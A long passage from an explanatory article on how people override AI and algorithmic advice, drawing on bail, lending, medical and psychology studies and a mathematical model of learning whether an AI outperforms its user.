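The researchers allowed for sampling error when they calculated these shares. They got similar results when they drew the line differently, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants. Nearly all the precision comes from comparing randomly assigned judges with each other. Without that comparison, worst-case bounds alone would allow the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to be anything from 0% to 98%.

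This method can't show whether any particular override was right. It also assumes that judges care only about misconduct. A judge who detained people for another reason would look unskilled, though the results were similar across types of misconduct and across defendants' race, age and education level. Because the comparison holds each judge's release rate constant, it doesn't show whether she released the right number of people.

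### A randomized trial of the advice itself

In the Dane County trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues randomized whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge didn't see the recommendation (943) | Judge saw it (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 195 | 162 |
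| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |

The judge disagreed with the tool in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen its advice, and in 24.5% when the judge had. The advice therefore changed some decisions, reducing disagreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

As with the lender's two batches of applicants, random assignment lets the researchers measure the effect of showing the advice exactly, apart from chance. Let p₀₁ be the share of all cases in which the judge demands cash from somebody who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and p₀₀ the share in which the judge gives such a person a signature bond. Then

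p₀₁(with advice) − p₀₁(without) = p₀₀(without) − p₀₀(with).

The court's records contain everything on the right-hand side, as well as the number of people given a signature bond who got into trouble. The researchers can therefore calculate the change in the judge's error rate, but not the rate in either group.

The study found no significant change, whether the outcome was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, and the estimates were fairly precise. The results were similar in cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it didn't, so there was no clear sign that seeing the advice helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject.

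The tool never decided any cases alone, so the trial gives only a range for how it would have done without a judge. The range is fairly narrow because the judge refused a signature bond against the tool's advice in only 70 of the 948 cases. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, it is about 15 percentage points wide, compared with 28 for the invented lender.

Even with this uncertainty, the tool alone would have made more needless demands for cash bail than the judge. The two mostly did not differ significantly in how often they released someone who then got into trouble. Which did better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For new crimes, the judge without advice did better if a needless demand for cash is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. The threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for new violent crimes. Below these thresholds the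 data don't show which did better, and they don't show the tool doing better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

The researchers conclude that replacing the judge with the tool would make decisions worse. For new crimes and missed court dates, these data don't support that conclusion if the two kinds of mistake are considered equally bad. The evidence against the tool is stronger for non-white arrestees, for whom its overall error rate on new crimes was significantly higher than the judge's.

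The design can also test a system that nobody used in court. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, the same information as the tool and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It also chose cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did.

They then tried to find when a judge should see the tool's advice. The best simple rule was to show it only when the scores for missed court dates and new crimes were fairly high and the tool also flagged a risk of violence. This rule cut the estimated error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the advice.

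The interim data cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present the results as an illustration of the method. They leave out other conditions a judge can impose, such as drug testing or monitoring. They also assume that advice in one case doesn't affect the judge's decision in another, so the analysis can't show whether the judge learned when to trust the tool.

### Why the two bail studies differ

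The judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly did worse than their algorithm, while the judge in Dane County seems to have done at least as well as the tool. These results are compatible because the studies test different things. Angelova et al. test whether a judge picks the right people to release, given how many she releases. Ben-Michael et al. test the tool's recommendations as they stand, including how many people it would release.

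Among the 943 people whose cases the judge decided without seeing the tool's advice, the tool recommended cash bail for 344 (36%) and the judge demanded it from 238 (25%). A tool that ranks people well can still do badly in this comparison if its cut-off for cash bail is too strict. If that happened in Dane County, a more lenient cut-off might make the tool's recommendations as good as the judge's decisions.

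### Hiring, child welfare, medicine and lending

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied managers who could overrule a job test. Nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed, but the study could compare different managers' hires. Managers who overrode the test more often ended up with worse hires. This comparison is fair only if those managers had similar applicants to choose from. It also describes each manager's hires as a whole, so some individual overrides may have been good.

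Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used a software fault to study overrides without relying on missing outcomes. A child maltreatment hotline had introduced a tool that scored the risk in each case, but the fault sometimes showed call workers the wrong score. Workers made decisions closer to the tool's assessments once they had it, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They seem to have had other information that made them doubt the score.

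This is good evidence that people can catch errors of that kind. It doesn't show whether the workers were right to override correctly calculated scores, which can also be poor predictors of what will happen to a child.

In medicine, Angelova and colleagues cite evidence on both sides of whether people are right to depart from guidelines. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied doctors who departed from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The researchers couldn't see how each patient would have done under the other treatment decision, so they checked whether the departures matched measurable differences in how much patients benefit from treatment. Most did not, and many doctors' decisions were no better than random. A doctor may still have had a good reason that the researchers couldn't measure. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close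 relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more.

Those two studies are about written guidelines. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) tested AI predictions with professional radiologists and found that the predictions did not make correct decisions more likely on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information.

The evidence from lending is weaker because the Commonwealth Bank of Australia study evaluated a credit score, not the decisions of staff who might overrule it.

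### An experiment with no missing answers

A laboratory experiment can show how good people's overrides are when no outcome is missing. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars' prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw photographs, technical details and an AI's advice for 16 cars, for a total of 3,840 decisions. Three car experts independently decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time.

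Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. The table gives the results per 1,000 decisions.

| | AI's advice was right (750) | AI's advice was wrong (250) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant followed it | 542 | 153 |
| Participant overrode it | 208 | 97 |

About 68% of the overrides rejected correct advice, almost the same as the 68.5% at the invented lender. Here, though, the researchers could count the mistakes directly.

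Participants had some ability to spot bad advice, since they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. But the AI gave right advice three times as often as wrong advice, so overriding would have helped only if they had rejected wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice. Participants were right 64% of the time. They would have been right 60% of the time if they had overridden the same number of recommendations at random, and 75% if they had always followed the AI.

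Some participants also saw explanations and separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical details. Those who saw both additions overrode right advice in 17.0% of their decisions, compared with 24.2% for those who saw neither. They also overrode wrong advice less often, in 8.9% of decisions compared with 10.9%. They were more accurate overall, but mainly because they agreed with the AI more often.

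Professionals wouldn't necessarily do as badly. The researchers recruited people with ordinary experience of used cars and excluded dealers and appraisers. The participants also saw the same photographs and details as the AI, whereas a judge or loan officer may learn something in person that the AI doesn't have.

### Overrides that use information the AI lacks

The data on judges suggest that some of them are mostly wrong when they override the AI and should follow it much more often. Other judges seem to know things the AI doesn't, and a rule against overrides would throw that knowledge away.

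Angelova and her co-authors compared the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm with the rest. The two groups had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for defendants with similar scores and records.

To find out what the better judges were doing differently, the researchers trained a new algorithm to predict judges' release decisions from the information available to the original algorithm. This imitation captures how a judge uses the recorded facts but leaves out everything else. The better judges did better than their imitation, so they were probably using other helpful information. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that the extra information they used made their decisions less consistent without making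 them more accurate.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address, and too little to some more predictive ones, such as an aggravating risk factor noted in the report. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they detained more people with low risk scores. This had no detectable effect on misconduct rates at the same release rate. In a survey, the weaker judges also put much more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

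An average can hide a group like the better judges. Suppose the invented lender has ten officers who each override the AI 200 times. Nine, like our officer, are each right in 63 of their overrides, and the tenth is right in 120. Together they are right in 687 of 2,000 overrides, or 34%. Banning all overrides would add 626 correct decisions, but banning them for everyone except the tenth officer would add 666, because her overrides are right more often than wrong.

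Conversely, if most officers made good overrides, a good average could hide a few whose overrides did a lot of harm. In either case, the lender needs estimates for each officer, and these are less certain than the average because each officer handles fewer cases.

### Why the override rate says little about quality

Suppose an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no decisions, and two people each override it 25% of the time. The one who overrides it only when it is wrong will always be right, while the one who overrides it at random will be right only 62.5% of the time.

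People also override predictions for reasons other than doubting their accuracy. A judge may agree with an algorithm about which defendants are riskiest but want to release more of them. A low override rate may also mean that people are afraid to disagree.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model this fear as an extra penalty for going against advice and turning out to be wrong. Suppose a default is four times as bad as turning away a good customer. A loan officer should then lend whenever the chance of default is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If a default after the AI advised denial also brings her blame that is five times as bad as turning away a good customer, she will lend against its advice only when the chance is at most 1/(1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. She will then turn down some applicants she knows to be good risks, even though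 her own information is better than the AI's.

The model also allows for blame when someone refuses against the AI's advice and going ahead would have been better. A lender can hardly ever assign that blame, because it doesn't see whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Its loan officers may therefore feel freer to refuse applicants the AI recommends than to lend to applicants it doesn't.

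Some evidence suggests that blame matters in court. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. These results fit the idea that judges face less blame when a released defendant gets into trouble if they can point to the algorithm's advice. A court could therefore have few overrides because its judges feel protected when they follow the algorithm, even if its advice is poor.

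The hiring managers who overrode most often got worse results, but the researchers learned this by looking at the people those managers hired. In the mid-Atlantic city, override rates would not have distinguished the best judges from the others.

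## Can a careful user learn whether the AI is better than they are?

De Véricourt and Gurkan show mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that a doctor may never learn whether an AI system's recommendations are better than her own judgment, even if she decides every case as well as she can and has no bias against the AI. She may keep changing her mind about a good AI indefinitely, or come to trust a bad one completely. Which failure she risks depends on how common the condition is. Both failures also depend on her ignoring evidence from patients whose outcomes she never sees.

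### Two opinions and a threshold

Each patient in the model either has cancer or doesn't, and the share who do is the base rate, p. The doctor forms an opinion and the AI gives a recommendation, each either positive or negative. Each has a sensitivity, α, which is the chance of a positive if the patient has cancer, and a specificity, β, which is the chance of a negative if the patient doesn't. In the model, the doctor and the AI make their mistakes independently.

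The doctor knows the base rate and her own accuracy. She also knows that the AI is one of two types, one better than she is and one worse. She knows how accurate each type is, but not which type she has. Her belief, b, is the probability she gives to the better type.

She orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer, given both opinions and b, is at least r, and never just to test the AI. The threshold r depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy, r is 20%. After a biopsy, she updates b by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Without a biopsy, b stays the same.

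The theorems assume two conditions. First, any single opinion must be enough to settle the decision, so that a positive puts the chance of cancer at r or above and a negative puts it below r. Second, if the doctor knew which type of AI she had, she would follow the better type whenever they disagreed, and follow her own opinion over the worse type's. She therefore relies on her own opinion when b is low and on the AI when b is high. In between, there may be a range where she orders a biopsy only if both opinions are positive, or a range where she orders one if either is positive.

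Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for the better AI, 70% for the worse one and 80% for the doctor. If p equals r, both conditions hold, and she follows the AI when b is above 50% and her own judgment when b is below 50%, with no range in between.

### What one biopsy does to her belief

The odds that the AI is the better type are b/(1 − b). While the doctor follows the AI, she orders a biopsy only when it recommends one. If the biopsy finds cancer, the odds are multiplied by α_B/α_W = 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29, where B and W stand for the better and worse types. If it doesn't, they are multiplied by (1 − β_B)/(1 − β_W) = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3.

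The logarithm of the odds therefore goes up by 0.251 after a correct alarm and down by 1.099 after a false one. Since each patient adds an independent step, the log-odds follow a random walk, and its long-run direction depends on the average step, or drift. For an AI whose real sensitivity and specificity are α and β, the drift per patient is

p·α·ln(α_B/α_W) + (1 − p)·(1 − β)·ln((1 − β_B)/(1 − β_W)).

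The first term is positive and the second is negative. The drift is zero at the critical base rate, which is p_B if the AI is the better type and p_W if it is the worse type. With these accuracies, solving 0.226p = 0.110(1 − p) gives p_B ≈ 0.33, and solving 0.176p = 0.330(1 − p) gives p_W ≈ 0.65.

While the doctor follows the AI, her trust in it grows if it gives more than about 4.4 correct alarms for every false one. That ratio depends on how many patients have cancer as well as on how good the AI is. An excellent AI gives many false alarms for each correct one if cancer is rare, and a mediocre AI gives few if cancer is common.

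When she follows her own opinion instead, she orders biopsies for the patients she suspects, whether the AI was positive or negative about them. The better AI is right about 90% of these patients, so the average step per biopsy is 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099, or +0.116. The worse AI is right about 70%, and the average step is −0.154. Both steps have the correct sign, and they would for any two types that differ, because she gets a biopsy result whichever recommendation the AI makes about those patients. The average step is then a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, with a plus sign for the better type and a minus sign for the worse. The divergence between two different distributions is always positive.

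### Where her belief ends up

De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this doctor with one who always follows her own opinion and one who always follows the AI.

| | Always follows herself | Always follows the AI | Follows whichever she believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better AI, p below p_B** | Learns the truth | Becomes certain it is worse | Never makes up her mind |
| **Better AI, p above p_B** | Learns the truth | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
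| **Worse AI, p below p_W** | Learns the truth | Learns the truth | Learns the truth |
| **Worse AI, p above p_W** | Learns the truth | Becomes certain it is better | Learns the truth or becomes certain it is better, by chance |

If p equals the critical value, the doctor who always follows the AI never settles, and the doctor who switches gets the same result as when p is just below that value.

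If p and r are both 20% and the AI is the better one, then 200 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the AI gives 180 correct alarms and 80 false ones. That is 2.25 correct alarms for each false one, so the doctor's trust falls while she follows the AI. Once her trust drops below 50%, she goes back to her own opinion, and the biopsies she then orders show her that the AI is usually right. Her trust rises above 50% and the cycle starts again.

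Over a long period her log-odds neither rise nor fall on average. They fall by an average of 0.043 per patient while she follows the AI and rise by 0.037 while she follows her own judgment, so she must be following the AI for about 47% of patients. Her decisions are right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% if she always followed the AI. She overrides it for about 14% of patients, and to an observer she would seem to dislike algorithms. In a summary published by ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, de Véricourt says that people often attribute such overriding to an intrinsic mistrust of machines, but that failure to learn may also be a cause.

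The other failure can occur at a lender, where the condition is that the applicant would repay. Suppose p and r are 70% and the AI is the worse type. Out of 1,000 applicants, it recommends 490 who repay and 90 who default. The officer sees 5.4 good loans for each bad one, which is enough to make her trust the AI more. She also follows its advice to reject the other 420, so she never finds out that half of them would have repaid.

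If an officer starts out 90% sure that this AI is better than she is, a standard bound on random walks gives at least a 50% chance that her confidence never falls to 50%. In that case, she becomes more and more certain while following the AI and being right 70% of the time, instead of the 80% she would reach on her own. If a run of early defaults takes her confidence below 50%, she begins to rely on herself and will probably discover that she is better.

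This could also happen to the invented lender. Of its applicants, 78.5% would repay, and r is 80% if a default is four times as bad as a lost customer. With the same accuracies as before for the officer and the two types of AI, both conditions hold, and p is well above p_W.

### Which mistake to expect

The conditions hold only if the base rate and the threshold are fairly close together. With these accuracies, p has to be between about 13% and 30% if r is 20%, which is entirely below p_B, and between 58% and 80% if r is 70%. If r is 50%, p has to be between 37% and 63%, and neither failure can happen because that whole range lies between p_B and p_W.

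So in this example the user is safe when the two mistakes are equally bad. When a missed case is much worse than a needless action, as in cancer diagnosis, the user may doubt a good AI forever. In lending, where a wrong approval is much worse than a needless refusal, the user may instead keep trusting a bad AI indefinitely. The safe range also shrinks as the two types of AI become more alike. If their accuracies are 82% and 78%, it runs only from 47% to 53%.

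The theorems do not cover some important uses. If 1% of the people in a screening programme have cancer and r is 20%, no single opinion of this quality would justify a biopsy, even one from the better AI.

The results on bail fit the model badly. Most of the defendants whom judges in the mid-Atlantic city released stayed out of trouble, so the base rate was probably high. With accuracies like those in the example, the judges should have learned that the algorithm was better than most of them, but they kept overriding it. They may have heard too little about how their cases turned out, or given the algorithm's mistakes too much weight.

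### When the doctor mistrusts the AI

De Véricourt and Gurkan model mistrust in two ways. In one, the doctor takes a weighted average of the chance of cancer given her own opinion and the chance given the AI's, with weight λ on her own, instead of combining the two opinions by Bayes' rule. As long as λ lies between two limits, the long-run results are the same as before, so this kind of mistrust affects when she overrides the AI but not what she eventually learns.

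The limits can, however, rule out every weight. With the example's accuracies, λ can range from 40% to 57% if p and r are both 50%, but no λ meets the limits if they are both 20% or both 70%. A doctor with p and r at 20% and λ at 45% would order a biopsy whenever either opinion was positive, whatever she believed about the AI. If she had the better AI, her drift would be negative, and she would become certain that she had the worse one.

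The other kind of mistrust affects what she learns from a mistake. Each time the AI turns out to be wrong, she multiplies the change in her log-odds by μ, which is 1 for an unbiased user and larger for a mistrustful one. In the lending example, with p at 70%, a μ of at least 1.25 guarantees that she recognises the worse type of AI, and she still recognises the better type if μ is no more than 2.06. An officer with μ between these values therefore learns which type the AI is in either case, which an unbiased officer can't count on.

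Mistrust does harm when μ is above 2.06. Between 2.06 and 4.80, she may end up certain that the better AI is worse, and above 4.80 she will. For the doctor with p at 20%, mistrust doesn't help at any level. She keeps hesitating about the better AI if μ is at most 2.06 and wrongly rejects it for good if μ is higher.

This would be hard to turn into advice, because the helpful range of μ depends on accuracies that no user knows, and a person can't easily choose to react 1.5 times as strongly to a mistake.

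### Two assumptions about accuracy

In the basic model, one type of AI is better overall than the user and the other is worse. Many real systems are better at some things and worse at others, and the researchers also analyse a case where one type is more sensitive and the other more specific. If the AI is the sensitive type, the doctor should order a biopsy only when she and the AI both give a positive opinion, and if it is the specific type, she should order one when either does.

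If the AI is the sensitive type, she always learns this. If it is the specific type, she wrongly becomes certain that it is sensitive whenever the base rate is at or below another critical value, and she may do so above it. Once she leans towards the sensitive type, she orders biopsies only when both opinions are positive, so every result she sees follows an alarm from the AI. The sensitive type gives more alarms, both correct and false, so every biopsy result, positive or negative, strengthens her belief that the AI is sensitive. The invented loan officer comes close to this rule, since 560 of her 620 loans went to people the AI had also recommended.

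The assumption that the doctor and the AI make independent mistakes matters most for the doctor who always follows herself, since her guaranteed success depends on it. If the assumption holds, p is 20%, and she starts with no prior view, she needs only about 40 biopsies on average, spread over about 125 patients, to become 99% sure that a better AI is better. But the result could be different if the same harmless shadows on a scan fool both of them. Among 1,000 patients, she would order biopsies for 160 people with cancer and 160 without. If 60 of the AI's 80 false alarms were among those 160 healthy people, and it missed 10 of the 160 cancers, it would be right in 250 of the biopsied cases and wrong in 70. Her log-odds that the AI is better would fall by about 14, and she would conclude that an AI with 90% accuracy was the worse type. A doctor and an AI that read the same scan, or an officer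 and an AI that read the same application, probably share some mistakes.

### What the unchecked cases can still teach

The doctor in the model learns nothing from patients who don't have a biopsy. But she knows what the AI recommended for them, and with p at 20%, the better AI gives an alarm for 26% of patients and the worse one for 38%. An AI that gives fewer alarms is therefore more likely to be the better type, even if she never checks the patients it cleared.

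De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in their appendix that a doctor who uses this evidence properly always learns which type the AI is. For a patient without a biopsy, she compares how likely each type was to produce the AI's opinion together with her own. In the example, both opinions are negative for 580 of every 1,000 patients with the better AI and 460 with the worse one, so each such patient multiplies her odds that the AI is the better one by 1.26. The AI is negative and she is positive for 160 patients with either type, so these patients don't change her odds.

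While she follows the better AI, the unchecked patients raise her log-odds by about 134 for every 1,000 patients and the biopsies lower them by about 43, so her trust now rises when it should. The same correction works for the officer following the worse AI at a base rate of 70%. That AI advises against 210 of every 1,000 applicants whom she would have approved, compared with 110 for the better type, and this evidence outweighs the good repayment record of the loans she makes.

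She can learn the truth even if she uses the evidence imperfectly. The researchers also consider a user who gives it a weight ε between 0 (ignoring it) and 1 (using it fully). In the example, the doctor learns the truth if ε is above about 0.32, and the officer learns it for certain if ε is about 0.21 or above.

In the model, missing outcomes prevent learning only if the user also overlooks what the AI recommended in the cases she didn't check. People plausibly do overlook this, since a doctor has no reason to think about the AI again once a cleared patient goes home. But the theorems assume that they do, so they can't be evidence for it.

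To make full use of the evidence, a user also needs knowledge that she may lack. An error about the base rate does little damage. A doctor who thinks it is 20% would still learn which of the two types of AI she has if it were really 50%. An error about what kinds of AI are possible is worse, because the frequency of alarms is good evidence only if she knows how often a good AI should give them. Suppose the AI misses half of all cancers but has a specificity of 90%. If a missed cancer is four times as bad as a needless biopsy, this AI does 50% more harm than the doctor would on her own at a base rate of 20%. But it gives few alarms, as the better type would, so a doctor who thinks she must have one of the two original types becomes certain that she has the better one.

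### Stopping too early on purpose

The doctor never orders a biopsy just to learn about the AI. A more far-sighted user would sometimes accept a worse decision now to make better ones later, but even she might never learn whether the AI is better than she is. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that doesn't know how demand depends on price. The shop's possible prices are like the levers of a two-armed bandit, a slot machine whose two levers pay out at unknown rates. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarise his finding that a seller who chooses optimally from a finite set of prices might never have complete information about demand.

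The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose an AI recommends lending to a kind of applicant the lender has always refused. Either 90% or 60% of these applicants would repay, and the lender thinks the two rates are equally likely. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, so the lender gains an average of 0.5 per loan if 90% repay and loses an average of 1 if 60% do. The lender values each later period at 95% of the one before.

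Lending to the group is worthwhile at first, since even the crude plan of lending until the first default has an expected value of about +0.56. But two defaults in a row cut the lender's belief that the group is good from 50% to 6%. Even if one more loan would then reveal for certain whether the group is good, that loan and all later ones would be worth 11b − 1 in total, where b is the lender's belief. This is negative when b is below 9%, so the lender should stop lending to the group. Since refused applicants provide no evidence, it will never have a reason to start again. A good group produces two defaults in a row one time in a hundred, so even a lender that experiments perfectly has at least a 1% chance of refusing good customers forever.

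The lender stops testing because tests cost money now and the information from them pays off later. A lender that cared as much about the distant future as about today would keep testing, and an organisation may be able to afford tests that one officer can't.

Harrison and colleagues study a seller who is closer to the doctor, because he follows a "myopic" policy of always setting the price that looks best for the next customer. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Once the seller gives the second formula a probability of two thirds, the best-looking price is 1. Both formulas predict a 50% chance of a sale at that price, so he learns nothing about which is true from a sale or a refusal, and he keeps charging 1 forever. Harrison and colleagues found two modified policies that avoid this problem and lose only a limited amount of revenue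 compared with a seller who knows the true formula from the start.

They also prove that if a seller uses Bayes' rule on all his evidence, his beliefs eventually settle, whatever prices he chooses, although not always on the truth. So the doctor who never stops changing her mind about a good AI can't be using all her evidence. She sees the AI's recommendation for every patient, whether or not she follows it. The lender gets no such evidence about the group it has stopped lending to, unless it looks outside its own files.

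## How do people judge an AI when the advice they reject is never scored?

The doctor in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model overlooks the patients she never checks but otherwise reasons perfectly. Real people also stop trying things that began badly, and they seem to fill in results they never saw. Psychologists have studied both habits, mostly in experiments without an AI. Most experiments with AI advice show people either every result or none, whereas the loan officer sees results only for the loans she makes.

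### Confidence from approvals that go well

The psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth argued in 1978 that people can grow very confident in poor judgment because they mostly see how the cases they accepted turned out. The hypothetical loan officer sees 88% of her loans repaid, which probably feels like skill. If she had picked 620 applicants at random, about 78.5% would have repaid. Most of her record comes from the quality of the applicants, and some of the rest comes from the AI's advice.

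Her record could improve while her decisions got worse. Suppose she became stricter and refused another 200 people, 170 of whom would have repaid. She would then make 420 loans, of which 376 (89.5%) would be repaid. Her visible success rate would rise by more than one percentage point, but the share of all applicants she judged correctly would fall from 68.7% to 54.7%.

### Giving up after a bad start

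In 2001, Jerker Denrell and James March described a related problem, the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, hot or cold. People repeat what went well and avoid what went badly, so they drop a good option that starts with bad luck and get no further results to correct their mistake. They do correct the opposite mistake, because they keep choosing a bad option that starts with good luck and see how it performs.

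Suppose 1,000 loan officers each try up to three loans that the AI recommends and that they would normally refuse. Such loans are repaid 85% of the time, and each officer goes back to refusing them as soon as a trial loan defaults. On average, 386 officers will give up, having seen none, half or two-thirds of their trial loans repaid. The other 614 carry on, and later defaults bring their estimates down towards 85%. The officers as a group now underrate the AI, although none of them disliked it to begin with and every default was real.

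Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits*, applied this idea to people who can choose whether to consult an AI. In each of 240 trials, forty participants watched moving dots and judged whether most were going left or right. After answering and saying how confident they were, they could ask for the AI's advice and then change their answer. The AI was right 81% of the time and participants' first answers 69% of the time, so asking should have helped. But participants asked less and less as the experiment went on. Some stopped after only a few trials, while others kept asking to the end. People asked more often when they were unsure.

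The researchers then modelled a user who counts her own and the AI's right and wrong answers. For herself and for the AI, she works out an optimistic estimate, a figure she is 90% sure the true accuracy doesn't exceed. She asks for advice if the AI's estimate, minus 0.1 for the time asking takes, is higher than her own.

She starts with a fairly firm view of herself and almost no view of the AI. Her optimistic estimate for the AI is therefore close to 1, or 0.9 after subtracting for the time it takes to ask, against about 0.8 for herself, so she asks. If that first piece of advice is wrong, her estimate for the AI drops to about 0.3, or 0.2 after the same subtraction. She still sees how her own answers turn out, and as long as she is right about 69% of the time, her estimate for herself stays well above 0.2 and she never asks again. One of the simulated users did this.

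All the simulated users began with the same beliefs, so luck alone made some of them give up and others persist. The model therefore produces algorithm aversion without assuming any prejudice against machines. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But Kumar and her co-authors matched the model only to the broad pattern of the data. The simulated users can also give up without seeing any errors, if the advice doesn't seem worth the time. The 40 real participants might have stopped for that reason, or because they were bored.

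The experiment hid the AI's advice from participants who didn't ask for it, though they still learned whether their own answers were right. Those who asked and then rejected the advice also learned whether their final answers were right, and because there were only two possible answers, this told them whether the AI had been right too. The loan officer, by contrast, sees every recommendation but gets no result when she refuses a loan. A participant could test the AI in a few seconds, but the officer has to risk a default.

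### Filling in the missing results

A user who stops testing the AI keeps the opinion she had when she stopped, unless she imagines how the advice she rejected would have turned out and counts those invented results as evidence.

In *Constructivist Coding* (2007), Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist found that even in a simple task, people who learned from selective feedback reconstructed their experience from what they knew about the task in general, instead of simply recording the outcomes they saw. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* (2010) followed up with three experiments in which either the participant's decision or the outcome itself determined whether she saw the result. The data supported the idea that people store an unseen outcome as the one they think was most likely.

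Neither study involved an AI, but the habit could badly distort how a user judges one. For example, the officer might assume that everyone she refused would have defaulted.

| How the officer treats the people she refused | AI right in the disagreements | AI right overall | Officer right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 30% (18 of 60) | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Counts them all as defaulters | 9% (18 of 200) | 76.2% | 92.6% |
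| Truth | 68.5% (137 of 200) | 76.1% | 68.7% |

If she fills in the missing results, her estimate of the AI's overall accuracy is almost exactly right, but only because two errors nearly cancel. She wrongly marks the AI down for 119 good applicants it recommended and she refused, and wrongly gives it credit for 120 good applicants they both refused. She greatly overestimates her own accuracy, so she thinks she is 16 points more accurate than the AI when she is 7 points less accurate.

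The 2010 findings don't necessarily imply that she would count every refused applicant as a defaulter. If a default is four times as bad as a lost customer, she should refuse anyone with less than an 80% chance of repaying, so she may refuse a man she thinks is 70% likely to repay. If she then fills in the most likely outcome, that he would have repaid, she should remember the AI as right about him. If she did this for all 140 people, she would score the AI as right in 158 of the 200 disagreements, or 79%, which is too generous. But people may not separate "I was right to refuse him" from "he would have defaulted", since a refusal is easier to defend if the applicant was a bad risk.

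Elwin and her co-authors also found that selective feedback did not impair people's performance, contrary to a common concern. This makes sense if people's expectations are mostly right, because the missing results they fill in from those expectations will also be mostly right. The finding is less reassuring when people are judging an adviser. A user who disagrees with an AI about the likely outcome expects the AI to be wrong, so whenever she fills in the result, she counts it against the AI. She could be good at the task and still have a very poor idea of how good the AI is.

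The two habits also differ in how hard they are to undo. Suppose the officer begins with a weak impression of the AI's disputed approvals, as if she had seen five of them and the AI had been right about two. If she ignores the 140 people she refused, her estimate stays at 40%. If she counts them as defaulters, it falls to 2 in 145, or 1.4%. The AI is actually right about 85% of these approvals. If the lender then finds a way to tell her how refused applicants really turn out, an officer who ignored them would need about two results on average to raise her estimate above 50%. An officer who counted them as defaulters would need about 200, if she gave the assumed defaults as much weight as real results.

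### An experiment on trusting strangers

Fetchenhauer and Dunning compared full and one-sided feedback in *Why So Cynical?* (2010), but their participants were judging other people, not an AI. They watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. Some learned how every stranger behaved, others learned this only about the strangers they had trusted, and others learned nothing.

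Jeremy Dean's *The Trust Gap* describes the design in more detail. Each of the 120 participants got €7.50 and could hand it to the person in a video. Doing so could turn it into €30, which that person could share or keep. Participants watched 56 videos and expected 52% of the people in them to share, but 80% did. Those who got feedback on everyone raised their estimate to 71% and handed over the money 70.1% of the time. They were less cynical than participants who got one-sided feedback or none. Whether or not participants were paid for accurate estimates, they underestimated how many strangers would share.

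The participants with one-sided feedback saw how the people they trusted behaved, and most of those people presumably shared. They could have concluded that strangers are generally trustworthy. They may not have done so because they gave themselves credit for choosing well, as Einhorn and Hogarth would predict, or because they assumed the people they turned down would have kept the money. On the second explanation, someone who trusted 65% of the strangers and saw 80% of those share would estimate that 52% of all the strangers would share. The comparison between groups can't distinguish between these explanations.

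People arrive at the laboratory already cynical, so one-sided feedback there didn't create the cynicism. *Trust versus Rationality*, by Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, reports two earlier studies in which participants put the chance that a partner would return money at 45% and 59%, when 79% and 90% of partners did. In the 2010 experiment, seeing every result corrected some of this pessimism, and seeing only some of the results corrected less. It is a plausible guess that one-sided feedback in daily life made people pessimistic in the first place.

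Another explanation for the pessimism is that people might systematically underestimate others to avoid serious mistakes, according to Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, which quotes Fetchenhauer's research group. Both explanations could be true, since a bias that began as caution would last longer if nobody saw the evidence against it. The group also says that the underestimation vanishes with full feedback, but by Dean's figures it shrank by about two-thirds, from 28 points to 9.

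### AI advice with every result or none

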